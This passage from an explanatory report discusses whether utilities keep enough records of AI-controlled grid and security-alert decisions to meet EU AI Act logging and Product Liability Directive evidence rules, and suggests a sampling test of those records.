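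The law gives companies mixed incentives to keep such records. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems will have to log events automatically, but the organisations that use them need to keep the logs for only six months unless other rules require longer. Injured people generally have three years to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive, so the evidence may be gone before they sue. But a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective until the defendant proves otherwise. A vendor with no records would therefore be worse off than one whose records showed that the controller had worked properly.

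Utilities seem poorly prepared. In October 2026, one expert told Utility Dive that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). This is one person's judgement, not a count, and it deserves less weight if the expert sells a remedy. Swidey, who does sell one, makes a similar complaint about AI that screens security alerts. If such a program reduces 10,000 events a day to 500 alerts, Swidey writes, most utilities could not reconstruct why it dismissed the other 9,500.

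A control room's SCADA system usually logs each breaker operation. The log would show, for example, that breakers opened at 02:40, but not which readings the model had used or how much weight it gave them. A utility could test its records by picking 20 of last year's commands at random and trying to reproduce each one.
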